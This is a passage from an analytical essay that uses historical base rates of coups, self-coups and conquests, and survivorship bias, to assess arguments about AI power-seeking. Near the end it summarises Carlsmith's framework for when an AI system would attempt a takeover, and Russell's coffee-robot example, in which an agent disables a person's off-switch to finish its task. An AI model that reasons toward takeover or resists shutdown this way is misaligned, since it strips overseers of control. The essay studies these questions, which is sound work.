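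Self-coups usually work. Zhu counts 87 successes in 110 attempts, or 79 percent, and Chin and Wright put the figure for elected leaders above 80 percent, compared with about half for ordinary coups. One explanation is that a president starts with far more means than a colonel, since he already commands the army and the police and doesn't have to persuade anyone that he is in charge. But presidents who expect to fail mostly don't try, so the success rate among those who tried is higher than it would be for presidents in general.

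On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. Within hours, all 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from his own party, voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

Researchers disagree slightly about what Yoon lacked. Goetze and co-authors classify Donald Trump's attempt to stay in office after losing the 2020 election as a self-coup. They compared it with other cases and concluded that the difference between successful and failed self-coups is military backing. Chin and Wright agree that most self-coups fail because generals and party leaders desert the president, but they note that military support isn't always decisive. Yoon had soldiers at the parliament building but almost no support from the legislators inside.

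The case shows how hard it is to say who has the means. As head of state and commander-in-chief of a large army, Yoon had the means for a self-coup by the simplest definition, but he couldn't get even his own party to go along. Many of the 2,000 leaders in the denominator were probably in a similar position, which would make 7 percent too low as a rate among leaders with a real chance.

### Did ambition bring them to office, or did office change them?

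Presidents are unusual people, since most of them spent decades trying to get the job. If they then refuse to give it up, the cause could be selection (people who love power are more likely to become president) or corruption (being president makes people love power). An ordinary person in the same position would be much more likely to step down if the cause is selection than if it is corruption.

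Suppose that a share *q* of ordinary people would try to overstay if they were president, and that such people are *k* times as likely as everyone else to reach the presidency. If office itself changes nobody, the odds that a president will try are

*k* × *q* / (1 − *q*).

If the rate among presidents is 30 percent and there is no selection (*k* = 1), then 30 percent of ordinary people would do the same. If *k* is 10, about 4 percent would, and if *k* is 100, 0.4 percent would. We can't determine *k* from a count of presidents.

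Even following one person over time may not show whether power changed them. When Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986, he blamed his country's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power". Grothe and Vaughan quote this remark because he is still president forty years later. Parliament repealed the two-term limit in 2005 and then, when he was 73, the age limit that would have kept him out of the next election. Four decades in office may have changed him. But he may also have said in 1986 what any new ruler would say, or he may have meant it without ever having faced the temptation to stay in power.

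It would help to find people who got power without looking for it.

### Rulers by birth

Hereditary rulers gain power with little selection for ambition. A king's eldest son usually becomes king whether or not he is ambitious or wants the throne. If rulers abused power only because ambitious people are more likely to become rulers, heirs should abuse it much less often than people who fought their way to the top.

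Some heirs have given power away. Jigme Singye Wangchuck became king of Bhutan at sixteen, with almost unlimited authority. He spent years pressing his reluctant subjects to accept a constitution and an elected parliament, then abdicated in 2006, before the first parliamentary elections.

Bashar al-Assad was training as an eye doctor in London when his elder brother, whom their father had groomed to rule Syria, died in a car crash in 1994. The family called Bashar home, and he became president in 2000. It is hard to attribute his rise to ambition. But when protests broke out in 2011, his forces fired on the crowds, and the civil war that followed killed several hundred thousand people.

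Power has passed from father to son in other republics too. Faure Gnassingbé took over Togo after his father died in 2005. In 2024 the National Assembly passed a new constitution that moved executive authority to a post with no term limit, which he now holds. Ilham Aliyev succeeded his father as president of Azerbaijan in 2003, and the country abolished presidential term limits in 2009.

These cases show that a person can reach power without seeking it and still use it catastrophically, which strict selection would rule out. They can't give us a rate, because they were chosen for being memorable. We would need a full list of heirs, including the unremarkable ones, to estimate how often this happens.

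Even a full list would leave some problems. Heirs grow up at court and learn from parents who held power, so they aren't a random sample of people. Families can also pass over a gentle son for a ruthless one. Heirs also inherit enemies, and might kill out of fear even if they had no great wish to rule. When Mehmed III became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had his nineteen brothers strangled. Any of them could have been the centre of a rebellion, and a prince who lost the succession could expect to die.

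Birth also gave a king's brothers, uncles and cousins the means to seize power: land, armed followers and a claim to the throne. In England, seven men became king between 1399 and 1485, and four of them (Henry IV, Edward IV, Richard III and Henry VII) took the crown from the reigning king. This period was chosen because it was exceptionally violent, but it shows that power grabs can become routine when several people have the means at once and the rules of succession are in doubt.

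### Power by lot

The cleanest way to remove selection is to hand out power at random. For centuries, the Athenians drew lots for most public offices and for the Council of Five Hundred, which prepared the assembly's business. Ambition could lead a man to put his name forward, but it didn't improve his chances in the draw. Officials served for a year and shared their duties with colleagues. But the Athenians elected their generals and used the lottery for offices too weak to threaten the city, so their history gives little evidence of what a randomly chosen person would do with an army.

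Psychologists have the same difficulty. The most famous experiment in which power was randomly assigned is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which Philip Zimbardo made student volunteers guards or prisoners in a mock jail. He planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days because some guards were humiliating the prisoners. For decades, textbooks presented this as proof that power corrupts ordinary people.

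The Stanford prison experiment is weak evidence that power turns people into tyrants. Archival recordings later showed that Zimbardo's team had pressed the guards to be tough, so some of the cruelty may have been obedience, and only some of the guards behaved badly. When two British psychologists ran their own mock prison for the BBC thirty years later, without coaching the guards, the guards were uneasy about using their authority and the prisoners overthrew them. The second study was not an exact replication, but if the role of guard reliably turned people into tyrants, it should have done so in both.

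Economists prefer a simpler design called the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and alone decides how much to share with a stranger. Many players share something, though they could keep everything. The economist John List found in 2007 that fewer players gave anything when the rules also let them take money from the stranger. Players seem to respond to what looks normal in the situation as well as to how much power they have, which makes sharing in the original game weaker evidence of restraint among people with complete power.

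Experiments like these control for means almost perfectly, because the rules set how much power each player has and chance decides who gets it. But the most harm a player can do is cost a stranger a few dollars.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States is at the other extreme. It was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. No state had ever had such an advantage over its rivals in destructive power, and some people wanted the United States to use it. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

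US President Harry Truman did not try to conquer anyone. In 1946 his government proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, on terms the Soviet Union rejected. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, he supplied the city by air for almost a year instead of fighting his way in.

Truman's failure to use the atomic bomb to pursue world conquest is the best example we have of restraint by someone with an overwhelming weapon, but his reasons are unclear. His advantage was smaller than it seemed, because the United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. American voters wanted their soldiers home, Congress controlled the money, and Truman had an election to win in 1948. He was willing to use the bomb in some circumstances, since he had used it on two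 Japanese cities in 1945. He may have held back because he found the idea of world conquest repugnant, because he would have lost, or because the idea never seriously came up.

Nor does his restraint tell us what another leader would have done. A monopoly in Stalin's hands might have ended quite differently.

### The worse the act, the weaker the evidence

The studies that control best for means measure the mildest acts. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows exactly what each person can do, but can't give anyone military power. Leaders who reach their term limits are a fairly good denominator, because they all run a country and face the same choice, but those who try to stay usually gain only a few more years in office. We don't even know whether the one candidate for world domination could have achieved it.

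| Who had the chance | How sure we are that they could have done it | What they could have done | How often they tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in a dictator game | Certain | Keep money from a stranger | Often, but it depends on the rules |
| Presidents at their term limit | Fairly sure | Stay in office for longer | 25 to 33 percent |
| National leaders, 1950 to 2022 | Unsure in many cases | Illegally take over other branches of the state | About 7 percent |
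| National leaders, 1900 to 1987 | Unsure in many cases | Kill a million civilians | About 0.5 percent (those who did it) |
| Truman, 1945 to 1949 | Doubtful | Dominate the world | No attempt in one case |

Among people who ran countries, overstaying was more than fifty times as common as mass killing. Much of this gap must exist because most leaders who would bend a constitution would never commit mass murder, which is reassuring. Plenty of leaders with obedient armies have killed nobody. But fewer leaders also have the means for mass killing. A president may need only a friendly court to get a third term, whereas killing a million people takes a loyal security force and years without effective opposition.

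## What the historical record leaves out

The rates given so far come from lists of events that somebody noticed and recorded. Such lists suffer from survivorship bias, the error of computing a rate only from cases that lasted or succeeded long enough to enter the record. Leaving out failures makes power grabs look easier than they are, and leaving out attempts of any kind makes them look rarer. The second error matters more for the reassuring argument about AI, which depends on how often people try to seize power and hardly at all on how often they succeed.

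### Plots that nobody recorded

The Cline Center's totals include plotters who took power, those who tried and failed, and those who were imprisoned before they could try. They leave out plotters who gave up and never mentioned it again. Of the 880 groups that tried to take power, 472 (54 percent) succeeded. Adding the 281 known conspiracies lowers the success rate to 41 percent of 1,161 plots. If there was also one undiscovered plot for every recorded one, the total doubles to 2,322 and the success rate falls to 20 percent.

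Doubling the total is a guess, but there is some evidence about how many plots the standard lists miss. In *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) studied Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia from 1949 to 1968. They built their own list without consulting existing ones, using Arabic and English newspapers, officers' memoirs, regional histories, and declassified CIA and British Foreign Office reports. Then they compared it with the existing datasets.

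| Who compiled the list | Successful coups | Failed attempts | Plots | Success rate, attempts only | Success rate with plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline Center (earlier version) | 11 | 6 | 6 | 65% | 48% |
| Ben Hammou and colleagues | 13 | 9 | 40 | 59% | 21% |

The new search changed the number of coups and attempts only slightly, but it found almost seven times as many plots. Earlier researchers had relied mainly on the *New York Times* and *Keesing's*, a digest of world news, so their lists left out every plot mentioned only in memoirs, archives and regional sources. For example, in May 1955 the Saudi authorities uncovered a plot by Egyptian-trained officers to kill several members of the royal family and set up a republic, and executed the plotters. The main Western sources never mentioned the plot, and the Cline Center listed no coup events of any kind for Saudi Arabia in those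 twenty years.

When Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne compiled their list of coups, they tested whether newspapers had covered some regions worse than others. They compared the share of coups alleged by earlier researchers that they could verify in each region, and the shares were similar everywhere. Ben Hammou and colleagues, who include Powell, point out that this test would not detect the bias if the earlier researchers had used the same newspapers, because they would have missed the same events.

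In *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, Marshall and Marshall (2016) say they are confident that their list of successful coups is complete. They describe their coverage of failed attempts as good and their coverage of plots as more questionable.

If the Cline Center had missed plots everywhere at the rate it missed them in these three countries, there would have been nearly 1,900 conspiracies instead of the 281 it recorded, and the worldwide success rate would be about 17 percent. But three Middle Eastern autocracies aren't enough to estimate the worldwide miss rate, because coverage may be even worse in countries that interested Western readers less and is probably better in democracies with a free press.

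Some recorded plots never existed, and counting them causes the opposite error from leaving out real ones. In 1979 Saddam Hussein used an alleged conspiracy to purge his rivals in Iraq's ruling party. Turkish courts later convicted more than 300 officers over a supposed plot called Sledgehammer. Many observers doubted both stories. Each invented plot lowers the apparent success rate and makes people seem more eager to seize power than they are.

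Plots missing from the record probably outnumber invented ones, at least in the three countries studied. If so, plots succeed less often than the record suggests, and people plot more often. Tripling the rate of plotting would still leave it close to zero for the population as a whole, but among officers who could stage a coup, the true rate might be 15 percent rather than 5 percent.

### Plotters choose their moment

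In January 1971 President Milton Obote of Uganda flew to a summit in Singapore. He had told his army commander, Idi Amin, to explain 40 million shillings of military spending in writing by the time he got back. Amin overthrew him while he was away. *Coups and Conflict* (Powell, 2012) quotes an interview in which Obote blamed the coup on the missing money. Amin's success is weak evidence of his chances in an ordinary week, with the president at home.

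Coup plotters, like presidents who attempt self-coups, wait for good odds, so they succeed more often than randomly chosen plotters would. Suppose 90 colonels have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 60 percent, and each will act only if his chance is above 40 percent. Thirty act, with an average chance of 50 percent, and about 15 succeed. A researcher who sees only these 30 attempts will conclude that coups work half the time, although only about 30 percent would have succeeded if all 90 colonels had acted.

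How good a chance a plotter waits for depends on what he has to gain and lose. If he gains *B* by succeeding, loses *C* by failing, and has a probability *p* of success, the attempt is worth making when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*). If winning the presidency is worth as much to him as avoiding execution, he should wait for even odds. If he expects to lose his job or his life anyway, as Amin may have, he has less to lose by trying and should accept worse odds.

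About half of all coup attempts succeed. If every plotter waited for at least even odds and judged them correctly, well over half would succeed, because many plotters would have much better odds than the minimum. So many plotters must accept poor odds or overestimate their chances. Waiting for the right moment raises the success rate, but plotters are far from perfect at choosing it.

Political scientists try to correct for timing with a selection model. The economist James Heckman developed the standard version for problems such as estimating wages, which researchers observe only for people with jobs. Powell applied a version of it to 151 countries between 1962 and 2008. One equation estimates the chance of a coup attempt in a given country and year, and a second estimates the chance that an attempt succeeds. The model estimates both together and allows for unmeasured factors that affect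 both, such as a leader's secret loss of support in the army.

Estimating the chance of a coup attempt separately from the chance that an attempt succeeds matters because the same policy can lower one and raise the other. Powell expected generous military spending to make soldiers more content and so less likely to attempt a coup. But it also gives them better training and equipment, which could make the coups they do attempt more likely to succeed. A researcher who studied only attempted coups might conclude that military spending endangers the president, even if it had prevented most of the coups he would otherwise have faced.

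A selection model can't fully correct for what the record leaves out, because its correction depends on assumptions about unmeasured factors. A plotter may know things that no dataset contains, such as which regiment will stay in its barracks. The model also uses data on country-years, so it is more informative about when coups happen than about the officers who might have led them.

Coup success rates over time weakly support the idea that plotters choose their moment. Marginal Revolution's *Coups are less frequent these days, but more likely to succeed* (2016) quotes an analysis in which 48 percent of coup attempts succeeded over the whole period, but 12 of the 18 most recent ones (67 percent) did. Coups had become rarer by then, so perhaps only plotters with good prospects still tried. But even if the true rate had stayed at 48 percent, 18 attempts would produce 12 or more successes about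 9 percent of the time. The analysis also starts the recent period in 2003 because the success rate rose then, which exaggerates the increase.

Waiting also makes attempts look rarer. A colonel who spends ten years waiting for a chance to seize power adds ten coup-free years to the data. Until he acts, researchers can't distinguish him from a colonel who has no wish to seize it.

### Conquerors who became famous because they won

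In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with roughly 500 soldiers, and two years later he had conquered the Aztec Empire. His victory alone doesn't show how often a small, determined group with better weapons can defeat a much larger society. Cortés is famous because he won, and an estimate would also have to count the similar expeditions that other Spaniards led in the same period.

- Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán in 1517. The Maya killed about half of his men, and he died of his wounds.
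- Juan Ponce de León tried to settle Florida in 1521 and died after local people attacked his party.
- Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón took about 600 settlers to the coast north of Florida in 1526. He died within months, and only about 150 of the settlers made it back.
- Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528. Four members of his expedition eventually reached Mexico overland.
- Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men and went on to conquer Peru.
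- Hernando de Soto landed in Florida with about 600 men in 1539 and spent three years looking for another Peru. He died by the Mississippi, and about half of his men survived.

With Cortés, that makes two conquests in seven expeditions, or 29 percent. The figure is imprecise because it comes from a short, hand-picked list. A fuller list would include more successes, such as the conquest of the Muisca in what is now Colombia, and more failures. Some of the failed expeditions also had no rich empire to conquer. But even a rough list gives a better idea of the odds than Cortés's case alone.

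The failures also change how we explain the successes, because someone who studies only winners will tend to credit their character for what was partly luck. Cortés disabled his ships so that his men couldn't retreat, which looks like brilliant leadership only because he won. In 1520 Narváez led a larger Spanish force to Mexico to arrest him, and Cortés defeated it in a night attack. Cortés also had tens of thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents.

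Napoleon is another example. He took power in a coup in 1799 and later dominated most of Europe. Six years before the coup, Charles-François Dumouriez, who had also won famous victories for the Republic, tried to march his army on Paris. His soldiers refused to follow him, and he fled to the Austrians. Dumouriez is just as relevant to estimating a victorious general's chances of seizing power in revolutionary France, but far fewer people have heard of him. Someone who knows only about Napoleon might overestimate those chances.

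Studying only famous conquerors exaggerates both the success rate of attempts to seize power and the damage a typical attempt does. It also understates how often people try, because it leaves out men like Dumouriez, who sought the same kind of power as Napoleon but failed.

### Attempts that never happened

Joseph Mobutu seized power in the Congo in 1965 and ruled until rebels drove him out in 1997. He came to fear his own army, so he weakened it and set up rival security forces. According to Powell, this deterred would-be plotters from attempting a coup. Congolese officers' inaction therefore does not show that they had no interest in power.

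The record of coups can't separate weak motives from strong guards. Let *w* be the share of powerful people who would attempt a power grab if they had a good chance of success, and *o* the share who ever get such a chance. If nobody tries without one, the observed rate of attempts is

*w* × *o*.

An observed attempt rate of 1 percent could mean that everyone gets a good chance and only 1 percent are willing to take it, or that half are willing but only 2 percent ever get the chance. We can't distinguish between these explanations by counting attempts more carefully.

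It would help to know how many officers were angry or ambitious but did nothing. Powell looked for data on this and found very little. Newspapers may mention a pay cut or a forced retirement if soldiers later attempt a coup, but when nothing happens, the grievance isn't newsworthy. Powell therefore had to use military spending per soldier as a rough measure of how content the army was.

Leaders' precautions sometimes show the danger of a coup better than the number of coups does. In November 1962, after the Saudi authorities discovered a plot by air force officers, King Saud grounded the whole air force and had the batteries taken out of the royal guard's tanks, according to a historian cited by Ben Hammou and colleagues. He clearly thought somebody might use the tanks against him.

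Comparing countries with strong and weak safeguards also helps. Versteeg and colleagues found that presidents tried to overstay their terms more often outside the strongest democracies. Presumably, some of the presidents who left office quietly in strong democracies would have tried to stay in weaker ones. But the two groups of presidents also differ in other ways, since a strong democracy may elect people who care more about its rules.

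Whether leaving out deterred attempts is an error depends on what we want to predict. If courts and rival security forces remain as effective next year as they were last year, the observed rate is a good guide to next year's attempts, and the ambitions of the people they deter don't matter. If these institutions might fail, or if we want to predict the behavior of someone they couldn't stop, the observed rate is too low. We would then need to know *w* itself, but we have only the product *w* × *o*.

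### Catastrophes that would leave nobody to record them

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to record it, and some philosophers think this makes our past a misleading guide to the risk of extinction. Scientists estimate the risk of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes from how often they have happened before. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this method systematically underestimates the risk of disasters that are incompatible with the existence of observers.

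If a catastrophe hit 500 of 1,000 Earth-like planets and killed everyone on 450 of those 500, 550 planets would still have inhabitants. Historians on only 50 of these, or 9 percent, would find a catastrophe in their planet's past, although the true rate was 50 percent. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, no historian would find one, however common it was.

Later critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that this is the same kind of bias as survivorship bias. The disagreement is about what one historian should conclude from a record with no catastrophes. Suppose she is comparing the dangerous theory just described with a safe one in which catastrophes never happen.

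According to the shadow argument, the historian should take her survival as given and consider only her planet's record. If the dangerous theory is true, ten in eleven living historians would find no catastrophe in their planet's record, compared with all of them if the safe theory is true. Her catastrophe-free record therefore favours the safe theory by only 1.1 to 1.

The critics say that the historian should also treat her own survival as evidence. A planet is certain to escape the catastrophe and have a living historian under the safe theory, but has only a 50 percent chance of doing so under the dangerous theory. The evidence therefore favours the safe theory by 2 to 1, and an astronomer watching the historian's planet from a safe distance would reach the same conclusion.

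Philosophers often defend the critics' view with a story about a firing squad. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and he survives. Although he could never have observed his own death, he should still suspect from his survival that they missed on purpose. Defenders of the shadow argument can reply that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas if a planet's inhabitants had all died long ago, its later historians would never have existed. Philosophers still disagree about when someone's existence counts as evidence.

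The dispute over the anthropic shadow matters less for human power grabs than for asteroids. Before nuclear weapons, no ruler had a realistic way to kill everyone, so the fact that none did is almost no evidence about rulers' intentions on either view. The argument also applies only to catastrophes that leave no observers. A permanent world dictatorship would leave billions of people alive, most of whom would know about it, so the shadow can't explain why we have never seen one.

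### What zero successes prove

With no world takeovers on record, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of people who had an independent chance. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from finding the success rate *p* at which there would be a 5 percent chance of no successes:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

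When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Demographers estimate that roughly 117 billion people have ever been born. If each counts as a trial, the rule puts the upper limit at 3 in 117 billion, or about 1 in 39 billion. This figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because almost all of these people were farmers, labourers or children who had no chance of ruling the world.

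Perhaps 30 people in history have come close to dominating a continent. Most lists would include Genghis Khan, Napoleon and Hitler, but there is no agreed list and 30 is a guess. With *n* = 30, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10 percent. That is almost four billion times higher than the earlier limit, even though the evidence is the same, since nobody in either group took over the world.

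Even 10 percent is probably too confident, because the 30 cases are not fully independent. Some of these people were rivals, and at most one of them could have won. Later rulers also learned from earlier ones, and their enemies learned how to form alliances against them. If the 30 cases carry only as much information as 10 independent ones, the upper limit rises to 26 percent. (The rule of three would give 30 percent, but it becomes less accurate when *n* is small.)

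The limit also applies to successes, not attempts. A record with no successes puts an upper limit on P(attempt given means) × P(success given attempt), and that product can be small because people rarely try or because those who try nearly always fail. If all 30 had tried to take over the world and failed, the rate of attempts would be 100 percent, but the rule of three would still give an upper limit of 10 percent for success.

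## Why most people do not try to seize power

A general may never attempt a coup because he has no wish to rule, thinks it wrong to shoot the president's guards, expects to lose, or is comfortable where he is. If the president sent his guards home, a general who had held back only because he expected to lose would become dangerous, but one with no wish to rule would not.

### When an attempt is worth making

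The odds a coup plotter should wait for depend on how good his life already is, as well as on what success and failure would bring. If *p* is his chance of success, he should try when

*p* × (value of winning) + (1 − *p*) × (value of losing) > value of not trying.

Suppose a general values the presidency at 1, a failed coup at −1 and his present life at 0.3. If a coup succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is 2*p* − 1, which exceeds 0.3 only if *p* is above 0.65. About half of all coup attempts succeed, so this general should pass up many opportunities that other plotters take.

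In general, the chance he needs is

(value of not trying − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of losing).

The next table shows how it moves when one of the three values changes. All the numbers are invented.

| What changes | Winning | Losing | Not trying | Chance he needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 65% |
| He cares less about ruling | 0.5 | −1 | 0.3 | 87% |
| He would feel terrible about the killing | 0.2 | −1 | 0.3 | Even certainty isn't enough |
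| Failed plotters go into comfortable exile | 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 42% |
| The president gives him a better job | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 80% |
| The president is about to arrest him | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | 10% |

Stronger palace guards would lower his chance of success, so he would reach the threshold less often, but they wouldn't change any of the thresholds. The last row resembles Idi Amin's position in 1971.

Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* analyses the same trade-off for an AI system that could try to take over the world. He names five factors: how satisfied the system would be without a takeover, how much it would value the result of a successful one, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, its chance of success, and how bad it would find failure. He argues that the classic case for worry assumes that takeover would be very easy and possible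 by many different routes. Such a system can ignore how bad failure would be, and if it objects to one route it can choose another. If takeover is harder, all five factors matter and the conclusion is much less clear.

In a footnote, Carlsmith calls his own 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting these trade-offs. One critic claimed that the report did not discuss the costs and benefits of a takeover at all. Carlsmith replied by quoting its passages on incentives, including one about a contractor called Bob, who doesn't steal from his client because he has no access to the bank account and would face legal trouble if he tried. The critic withdrew the charge, but Carlsmith agreed that the report's discussion of why so many agents would seek power was among its weakest parts.

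### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

Perhaps most people don't want to rule. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that we confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution. Clever primates used their intelligence to gain status, which helped them reproduce. But in their view, intelligence only helps an animal get what it already wants, and doesn't create a wish to dominate. Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *We're told to fear robots*, a book extract in Popular Science, tracing the fear of a robot uprising partly to a Nietzschean idea of the will to power.

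LeCun and Zador's evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans mostly live alone. The males of both species do fight, because winning gives them access to females. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, though they cite no studies on this point.

These observations fit the incentive condition equally well. Males fight where winning brings them mates, and a solitary orangutan has little to gain from ruling other orangutans. In humans, testosterone correlates weakly with aggression.

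All nine leaders on Rummel's list of mass killers were men, but this is weak evidence of a male drive, because nearly all national leaders in that period were men. A fair comparison needs women who also held power, such as European queens. The economists Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish compared European kings and queens between 1480 and 1913 and found that states were more often at war under queens. This was partly because other states attacked unmarried queens, but married queens were also more likely to attack than married kings. Going to war isn't the same as seizing power, but Catherine the Great also seized power, by overthrowing her husband in 1762.

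Some people seek power and later give it up willingly. Diocletian abdicated as Roman emperor in 305, twenty years after fighting a civil war for the throne. According to an ancient account, when his former colleagues asked him to come back, he told them that they wouldn't suggest it if they could see the vegetables he had grown. Because he had once fought for power, his abdication shows that people can lose the desire for it, but not that some people never have it.

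In a Facebook debate about LeCun and Zador's article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that an agent can seek power without a drive to dominate, because power is useful for almost any goal. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off before it finishes, but the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan is to press the button so that it can finish fetching the coffee.

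If the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 percent chance that the person will switch the robot off, the robot's expected value is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is better however small the risk, but here it is better by only 0.01, so a penalty of 0.02 for pressing would reverse the choice.

Zador's objection was about such penalties. He argued that a robot that attacks humans risks retaliation, so killing them makes sense only if nobody can hurt the robot, and in that case it would have gentler ways to protect its off switch. LeCun added that goals an agent adopts as a means to something else are weaker than built-in drives, since otherwise orangutans would dominate each other. He also thought designers would have to be stupid to leave out safeguards. Russell replied that pressing the button was still the best plan in the problem he had defined.

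Russell is right that an agent can want power without having a separate drive for it. A doctor with no interest in giving orders may still want to run the hospital so that she can hire more nurses. But the coffee robot example shows only that there is *some* reason to seek power. Zador was right to raise the separate question of whether that reason outweighs the reasons against.

Many people wouldn't enjoy ruling, perhaps because they lack a drive to dominate, but this doesn't explain why they pass up power that would help them get other things they want.

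### Conscience and attachment to others

Someone may want power, expect to get it, and still think it wrong to take it. Conscience is easiest to observe when wrongdoers are unlikely to be caught. In a 2019 study, Alain Cohn and colleagues had research assistants hand in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets to employees at hotels, banks and other public places in 40 countries. The researchers then counted how many employees contacted the supposed owners. About 40 percent did so when the wallet held no money, and 51 percent when it held about 13 dollars. If the employees had cared only about themselves, the money should have made them less likely to get in touch.

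Returning a lost wallet means giving up much less than power, though, and people with normal consciences have done terrible things. In July 1942, a German police battalion was ordered to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. Its commander, in tears, offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen out of nearly 500 accepted at once. The historian Christopher Browning estimated that 10 to 20 percent eventually avoided taking part. Many of the others didn't want to look weak or leave the job to their comrades. Attachment to other people can therefore make violence easier as well as harder, depending on who those people are.

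People with little conscience provide another test of the explanation. Psychologists often estimate that about 1 percent of adults are psychopaths, which would be roughly 60 million people worldwide. Nearly all of them never attempt a coup, so something else must be restraining them, or the idea never occurs to them. Carlsmith includes the second possibility in his list of what an agent needs before it can choose a takeover. One of his examples is a sociopath who would happily rob an elderly neighbour but hasn't thought of it.

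Other people's consciences can also restrain someone who lacks one, because he needs their help. A ruler can't kill a million people by himself. Dumouriez's soldiers, for example, were more loyal to the Republic than to him, which lowered his chance of success.

### Even matches and punishment

Humans are fairly evenly matched. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others. The strongest person also has to sleep. A would-be dictator therefore needs allies, and he has to recruit them before his opponents discover his plans.

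People were punishing would-be rulers long before states existed. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied accounts of hunter-gatherer bands and concluded that their members regularly joined forces against men who tried to dominate them. They mocked such a man, ignored his orders or moved away without him, and in extreme cases killed him. This is good evidence that poor odds restrain people. It is also evidence against the idea that people generally lack the motive, because a band would hardly need these defences if nobody wanted to dominate it.

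Presidents at the end of their terms fit the same explanation, since they try to stay in office more often outside the strongest democracies. The rest of the evidence is harder to interpret. Army officers in stable democracies almost never attempt coups, but all the explanations predict this, because a coup there would probably fail, most officers would think it wrong, and they have decent pay and pensions.

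Nelson Mandela is a better test because his odds were excellent. He could legally have sought a second term as president of South Africa in 1999 and would almost certainly have won, but he retired. A second term would not have been a power grab, so his retirement shows only that poor odds weren't why he gave up power.

Terrible odds don't always stop people either. In 1970 the novelist Yukio Mishima and four followers took a general hostage at a military base in Tokyo. Mishima gave a speech from a balcony, urging the soldiers below to rise up and restore the emperor's power. They jeered at him, and he went back inside and killed himself. He had prepared for his death, so he may not have expected to win. Someone who prefers a glorious failure to ordinary life has reason to try even when the odds are hopeless.

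### Deals that beat fighting

A person who would probably win a fight may still do better by making a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders ever go to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would be better off if they could agree on the same outcome without fighting.

In his model, two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*. The war also causes losses of *a* for A and *b* for B, measured on the same scale. A can therefore expect *p* − *a* from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*.

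Now suppose they agree that A will get a share *x*. A prefers this to war if

*x* > *p* − *a*,

and B prefers it if 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *b*, which is the same as

*x* < *p* + *b*.

Both sides prefer any share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. This range is *a* + *b* wide, so the more the two sides together would lose by fighting, the more deals they both prefer to war.

Fearon gives an example in which two people are dividing 100 dollars. Each can pay 20 dollars to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each person (half of 100, minus 20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than 30 dollars. Fearon assumes that neither likes gambling for its own sake. He thinks few national leaders have been that kind of gambler, with Hitler as a possible exception.

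If such deals always exist, something must stop people from reaching them when wars break out. Fearon considers three obstacles.

- **Private information.** If both people in the example are sure they will win, each expects 80 dollars from fighting, and no division of 100 dollars gives both of them that much. They could try to compare their strengths honestly, but each has a reason to bluff.
- **Promises that won't hold.** A deal may depend on one side keeping its word later, when it would gain by breaking it.
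- **Things that can't be divided.** Only one prince can sit on a throne. Fearon finds this the least convincing obstacle, because the sides can usually pay compensation, trade one issue for another or take turns. Mafia bosses have drawn lots for building contracts.

Robert Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are a form of the commitment problem, in which the parties cannot credibly promise to keep an agreement.

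Presidents and generals bargain too. A general might accept a cabinet seat and a bigger budget in exchange for leaving the president in office. But a year later, once the president has replaced the general's friends in the army, he may have the general arrested. A general who expects this may prefer a risky coup now to a generous offer he can't trust.

Fearon's model also treats each state as a single actor, and it deliberately sets aside leaders who benefit from war while their citizens suffer the harm. This omission matters more for coups than for wars between states. The general who leads a coup may take power while his soldiers die fighting for it, so he can gain from a fight that leaves everyone involved worse off overall.

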